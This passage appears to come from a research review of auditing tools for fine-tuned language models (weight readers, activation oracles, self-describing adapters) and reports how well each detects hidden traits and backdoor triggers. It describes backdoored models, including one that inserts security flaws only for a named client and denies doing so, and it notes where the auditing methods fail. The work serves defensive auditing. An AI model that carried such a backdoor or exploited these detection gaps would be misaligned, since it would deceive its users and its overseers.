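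*svd on weight differences for model auditing* uses a much simpler method, which keeps only the strongest component of each weight change. It succeeded on 85–98% of the benchmark's models trained on documents but only 18–38% of those trained on transcripts. The *blessed_run_2* reader scored 71.4% and 50.0% on the two groups trained on documents, and 57.1% and 42.9% on the two trained on transcripts. It therefore did better than the simpler method only in the harder cases, where no training text describes the behaviour. The writers trained by Swadha and colleagues also did poorly in such cases, recovering only 1–2% of the instructions from adapters trained on behaviour alone, even though these writers run the adapter.

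### Hidden traits and triggers

*Subliminal Learning* describes how a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a model prompted to love owls generates only sequences of numbers, and a model trained on those numbers can pick up the preference. Reading the training data wouldn't reveal this. *LoRAcles* reports that its reader models can detect such changes. If so, they can do more than summarize the training text, which contains only numbers. A convincing test would also include models trained on numbers from a source with no preference, to see how often the reader model names an animal anyway.

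The paper also claims the first non-trivial results at describing semantic triggers, which depend on the meaning of a request. In the tests of *blessed_run_2*, at least one of four answers named the trigger for 12 of 20 backdoored models (60%), and 30% of all answers were right. Five training cycles later, this share of models had fallen to 35%, so the result is unstable.

This is still encouraging, since Goel and colleagues' adapters recovered none of their three-digit codes. But the codes were harder to recover, because a language model can guess a plausible semantic trigger from the behaviour, whereas the behaviour gives no clue about an arbitrary code.

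### Activation Oracles and behaviour that no prompt sets off

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles receive these activations in place of ordinary word vectors. According to the summary in *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), training on varied tasks helped the oracles answer unfamiliar questions, and the best ones matched other methods that use a model's internals.

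An Activation Oracle depends on what the subject model is processing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses models that each hint at a secret word without writing it. The auditor first sends a message such as "Hint me" to make the word active, then questions the oracle about the activations.

Suppose a model adds a security flaw to its code only when a request mentions a particular client, and no tester thinks of that name. Asking the model directly fails if it has learned to deny the behaviour. An Activation Oracle receives only activations from requests without the name, where the part of the network that produces the flaw may be inactive. A self-describing adapter might reveal the habit of writing insecure code, but probably not the client that triggers it. A weight reader doesn't need a request that contains the name, because the changes that detect the name and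 cause the flaw are already in the weights. But those changes may fall outside the 16 directions it reads from each matrix, or it may fail to interpret them.

Activation methods can still recover some information here. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text, enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. That might reveal that this model was trained on code, but the trigger is a much finer detail. *Watch the Weights* notes more generally that activation methods often need text similar to the unknown training data.

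| Task | Suitable tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening many adapters for one base model | weight reader | it never has to run the adapters |
| Looking for behaviour with an unknown trigger | weight reader, then tests of its suggestions on the model | its input doesn't depend on the test prompts |
| Describing one fine-tune that the auditor can run | self-describing adapter | it uses the model's own computation |
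| Explaining a particular suspicious answer | activation reader | the relevant state is active at that moment |
| Finding out what a model says openly | plain questioning | it needs no training |

### Checking that a description comes from the weights

*LoRAcles* acknowledges that its readers are prone to producing fluent descriptions that are entirely invented. The basic control is to give the reader another fine-tune's weights and compare the results, as the card for the 30-billion-parameter reader does. The first version of the dynamic-rank reader did equally well with the right and the wrong weights, and it scored 0% on AuditBench. ceselder's *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)* describes a similar case in which the added directions were too weak to affect the reader. Doubling their strength gave a loss of 1.926 with the right fine-tune's weights and 2.470 with another's.

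A control that swaps in the wrong adapter has to change the part of the input that the model relies on. Swadha and colleagues built a writer that received an encoding of an adapter, along with instruction lines that a separate step had retrieved using the weights. It recovered 22.7% of the key instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with a wrong one, presumably because the retrieved lines stayed the same. The encoding contributed almost nothing, since a simpler writer that used only keywords and retrieved lines recovered 22.3%. The simpler writer's score fell to 1.6% when the adapter was wrong.

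Passing this test doesn't show how often a reader raises false alarms. Measuring that requires testing the reader on harmless fine-tunes and empty updates, and the LoRAcle cards don't report results for either. Empty updates could be a particular problem for the 30-billion-parameter reader, because the released code turns an update of all zeros into arbitrary directions and scales them to full strength. The size of those directions therefore doesn't indicate that nothing changed.

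A model that reads weight changes should also indicate when it is uncertain, and LoRAcle training may discourage this. The rows shown on the training data's page include four yes/no questions, and the answer to all four is "yes". If the rest of the data is similar, the model never learns to answer "no". *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* studies whether models that read activations can give reliable confidence estimates, using the secret words as exact answers. LoRAcles need a similar test that includes models with no secret.

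A stricter control is to change the subject model and check that the meta-model's answer changes to match. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) does this for models that report their own activations. It switches individual features on and off, and counts a report as faithful only if it is accurate both on ordinary inputs and after these changes. For a meta-model that reads weights, one could remove the components responsible for a behaviour, confirm that the subject model no longer shows it, and see whether the meta-model still reports it.

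### The case for general weight readers

Atkinson gives the basic argument for reading weights, which is that they and the architecture fully determine what a network does on every possible input. The other argument is that people can't inspect the weights of large models by hand, whereas one trained reader model can examine any number of fine-tunes. Developers can also improve the reader model by generating more training examples.

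The evidence that training on more LoRAs steadily improves results is mixed. *LoRAcles* reports smooth gains up to 100,000 LoRAs but says the method may need refinement to scale further. In *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, increasing the number of LoRAs from 2,500 to 25,000 raised the share of right answers on AuditBench from 4.8% to 9.8% but lowered it on the trigger test from 15.0% to 6.2%. The trigger test has only 20 models, so that decline may be noise. The larger runs also trained for more steps, so the gains may not come only from the extra LoRAs.

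Readers also perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of fine-tune. In *LoL LoRAcle v1*, ceselder applied a reader to LoRAs for ordinary language tasks, and its loss was 4.09. Further training on 1,130 of these LoRAs reduced the loss to 1.32. Part of the drop may come from learning a new style of answer, but the original reader clearly did not work well on these LoRAs.

All these readers need a known base model because they read how a model's weights differ from it. Reading complete weights is much harder. iter.ca points out that separately trained models share less structure and probably represent the same concepts differently.

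Kabra and colleagues tried this approach on transformers with only about 2,000 parameters. Their reader, a language model with 3 billion parameters, receives each row of each weight matrix as one token. They first trained a reader to calculate a network's output from its weights. When it processed a feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, the same as a classifier that ignores the block's weights. It reached 99% only when ordinary code split the calculation into five passes and handled the steps in between.

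Kabra and colleagues then trained a reader to answer questions about harmless defects, such as neurons that never activate, and used its answers to look for backdoors. Although its training included no backdoored networks, the reader achieved an AUROC of 0.93 on standard backdoors and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. A statistic designed to detect standard backdoors did slightly better on them but no better than guessing on faint ones (0.45, compared with 0.77 for the reader). At the threshold where it caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. They expect the approach to become too computationally demanding beyond a few million parameters without compression.

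Pretraining is harder still for a LoRAcle. The only earlier weights it could subtract are the random starting values, which developers rarely publish, and the change from them would be far more complex than a small LoRA. Sixteen directions would cover less than 1% of the 2,048 possible input directions of each matrix. *LoRAcles* says that its readers currently pick up only the most salient changes, even in fine-tunes. Training a reader for this task would also require thousands of pretrained models rather than thousands of LoRAs. A developer could instead compare successive checkpoints from one pretraining run, which would give smaller changes and a known starting point, but the reader would still have to learn what such changes look like.
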